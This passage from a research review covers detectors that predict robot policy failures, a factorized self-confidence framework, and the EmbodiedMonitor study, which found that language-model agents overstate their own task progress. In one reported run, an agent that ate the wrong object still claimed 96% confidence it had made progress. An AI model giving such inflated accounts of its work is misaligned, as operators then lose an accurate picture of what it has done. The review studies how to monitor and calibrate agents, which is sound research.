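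Most recent work on such predictors concerns robots that follow written instructions. Their policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for these models, a network of one or two layers. Its input is the activations of the policy's final layer, just before the policy turns them into an action. One version scores each time step separately and adds up the scores as the run proceeds. The other uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a running memory of earlier steps. The researchers kept both versions small so that they would not memorise the training tasks.

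The detector also needs a threshold for raising the alarm, which *SAFE* sets from recorded runs using a method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, an engineer notes the highest failure score in each of 100 successful runs and picks a threshold that 90 of those scores stay below. About one successful run in ten should then cause a false alarm. In *SAFE* the threshold changes during a run, because a score that is normal late in a task may be alarming at the start.

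The promised false-alarm rate depends on new runs resembling the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour break this assumption. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends *SAFE* to handle changed conditions. It keeps the robot's policy fixed while training, calibrating and testing the detector, so the detector is a probe in the sense used here.

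### How well the detectors transfer

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.991 for its detector on four simulated tasks with the policy π0.5. On a physical robot, the best of the detectors chosen in advance scored 0.84, with an uncertainty interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

The researchers had few recorded failures on the robot, at most 11 for a task with a stove and 14 for one with cups. To test whether this explained the drop, they cut their simulated data for another policy, OpenVLA, to the same numbers of failures and successes. The detector's median AUROC was still between 0.86 and 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 on the two robot tasks, so the shortage of runs was not the main cause. They attribute the difference to how much of each failure the recordings capture.

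Some of the alarms in simulation also came suspiciously early. On two sets of tasks, a detector that used all the activations raised between 29% and 38% of its alarms before the failure had begun. A detector based on a smaller set of named features raised between 7% and 21% of its alarms that early. Early alarms may be real forecasts, or the detector may have learned to recognise scenes in which the robot often fails, whatever the robot is doing at the time.

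*ActProbe* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a policy's deeper activations mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, and that a small probe has trouble separating them, which limits transfer to new tasks. Its detector uses only the robot's actions, so it can also be used on commercial models whose activations are not available.

Identifying the kind of failure is harder still. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests a probe that names what went wrong after its first alarm. One version of it performed as follows:

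| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, simulation | 39.3% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| New skills, simulation | 39.7% | 27.0% | 14.3% |
| Real robot | 57.2% | 15.8% | 20.0% |

When the task or skill was new, the probe kept some of its advantage over guessing in simulation but lost all of it on the real robot. An operator could not have used its diagnosis to decide how to intervene in an unfamiliar task.

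These detectors are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents. OpenVLA and π0.5 learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, which doesn't produce a value network. A detector for the StarCraft agent could use its value estimates as well as its activations, which might make the task easier, but any situation-dependent errors in those estimates would also affect the detector.

### Competence as several separate factors

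SRI's scores contain no standard of what counts as good enough. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, start from one. They define an agent's competencies as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects of it if it is to carry out tasks to a desired standard. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides the assessment into five factors:

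| Factor | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Whether the agent can expect results that meet the standard |
| Solver quality | Whether its decision-making algorithm is good enough for the task |
| Model quality | Whether its model of the world and its data are valid |
| Alignment quality | Whether its objective matches what the user intends |
| Past experience | How it has performed before |

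In the gridworld, an agent that goes round the pit on the wet floor reaches the goal in 90% of runs. It is competent for a user who requires 80% but not for one who requires 95%. The agent's Value, Confidence and Familiarity are the same for both users. Outcome assessment would give them different answers, because it simulates the agent's behaviour and compares the likely results with the user's requirement.

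The separate factors also make it clearer which mistakes a good result does not rule out. Suppose the agent's model of the world wrongly assumes a dry floor. Its simulated runs would all succeed, so outcome assessment would be excellent, and only a check of the model's quality could reveal the mistake. If the designer had instead mistyped the pit's reward, finding the error would require a check of alignment.

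However, Israelsen and colleagues give working methods for only two of the five factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. They describe the other three as fundamentally difficult to compute. These include model quality and alignment, which correspond to new conditions and the wrong reward, so the framework includes the two hardest parts of the argument but has no way to measure them yet. It is also designed for agents that plan with an explicit model of their environment, which many deep reinforcement learning agents lack.

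### Asking agents how they are doing

Agents built on language models can report how well they think they are doing. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports are reliable. Eight models, including versions of GPT-6.1, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8, each attempted the same 100 household tasks in a simulator. Before, during and after each task, the model stated which requirements it had met or would meet, and gave a probability that its answer was right. The researchers checked the answers against the simulator's records.

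The experimenters sometimes made an action fail or undid its result without telling the model. For example, the agent might drop an object it had just picked up. About half the runs contained at least one such disturbance.

All eight models overestimated their progress, and by more as the task went on. Late in a task, their estimates were between 10.6 and 22.0 percentage points too high. One model was told to eat bread but picked up an eggplant and ate it, and reported 96% confidence that it had made progress. In another run, a disturbance made the agent drop its bread. The model treated the empty hand as evidence that it had finished eating, although the bread was visible on the floor.

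Such mistakes also affected the models' forecasts of the final result. When a model wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same step, its predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, and the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points.

The researchers measured the fit between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and calculated

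ECE = Σ pₖ · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If a model is 95% confident in half of its answers and gets 75% of them right, and is 55% confident in the other half and gets 55% of those right, the error is 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10, or 10%. For forecasts made before the task began, the models' errors ranged from 14% to 55%.

Yang and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to correct each model's stated confidence, then tested it on tasks they had left out of the fitting. The error fell for every model and every type of judgment. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it fell from 55% to 13%.

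Well-calibrated confidence can still fail to distinguish right judgments from wrong ones. After the correction, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a calibration error of only 0.03% when judging whether its last action had made progress, because its corrected confidence was almost the same every time and equal to its average accuracy. Its original confidence had separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, and the correction could not improve on that because it preserves the order of the scores. An operator would learn how often the model is right on average, but almost nothing about which judgments to doubt. GPT-6.1 Terra did far better when judging its current progress, with an AUROC of 0.93.

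EmbodiedMonitor tests models' stated answers, while SRI's scores and the robot detectors use signals inside the network. Nobody has compared the three approaches on the same runs. EmbodiedMonitor's design would suit this comparison because its simulator records what has happened at every step.

### A fair test of the readings

The StarCraft II agent would suit a fair test of SRI's scores, since it wins 36% of its runs and fails in several different ways. Researchers would train a predictor to estimate the probability of a win from the scores up to a given step. The label would be whether the command centre was captured, and the agent's own reward would not be used.

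Researchers should test the predictor in conditions that its training runs did not contain. They could train it on runs that begin with marines and test it on runs that begin with marauders, or leave certain arrangements of obstacles out of training. They should hold out whole runs rather than single time steps, although even that would not be enough for Breakout, where the runs are identical. Some tests should also use an opponent trained to beat the agent, as in the KataGo experiments.

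Several simpler predictors should take the same test:

- **The average result.** This predictor gives every run a 36% chance.
- **Elapsed time.** Since 39% of runs time out, a run that is still going near the limit will probably fail, and a clock is enough to predict that.
- **Observations only.** This one gets the number and type of units and their positions, including whether the agent has aircraft, but nothing from the agent's networks.
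- **Actions only.** *ActProbe* shows that this can be a serious competitor.

We learn something about the agent from the scores only if they improve a forecast already based on the observations, actions and time step. The comparison should be between runs at the same step, so that no predictor does better just by distinguishing late steps from early ones.

A calibration curve would show whether, for example, the agent wins about 70% of the runs that the predictor gives a 70% chance of success. Researchers should draw a separate curve for each new condition, because forecasts that are too high in one and too low in another can look accurate on average.

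The Brier score would guard against calibrated but uninformative forecasts like Gemini's. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a failure as 0. If the win rate stays at 36%, always predicting 36% gives a score of 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.23, so a useful predictor has to score lower.

If operators will use the forecasts as alarms, researchers should fix the threshold before the test and report false alarms, missed failures and the time left to intervene. Speed alone is a poor measure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a detector can achieve a short detection time by raising the alarm at the start of every run. Researchers should therefore also label when the failure began in each failed run, so they can tell an early warning from a lucky guess.

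SRI has published the data from its experiments with the three agents, so researchers could make the comparison with elapsed time and observations without training a new agent. Testing the hostile conditions would require new runs.
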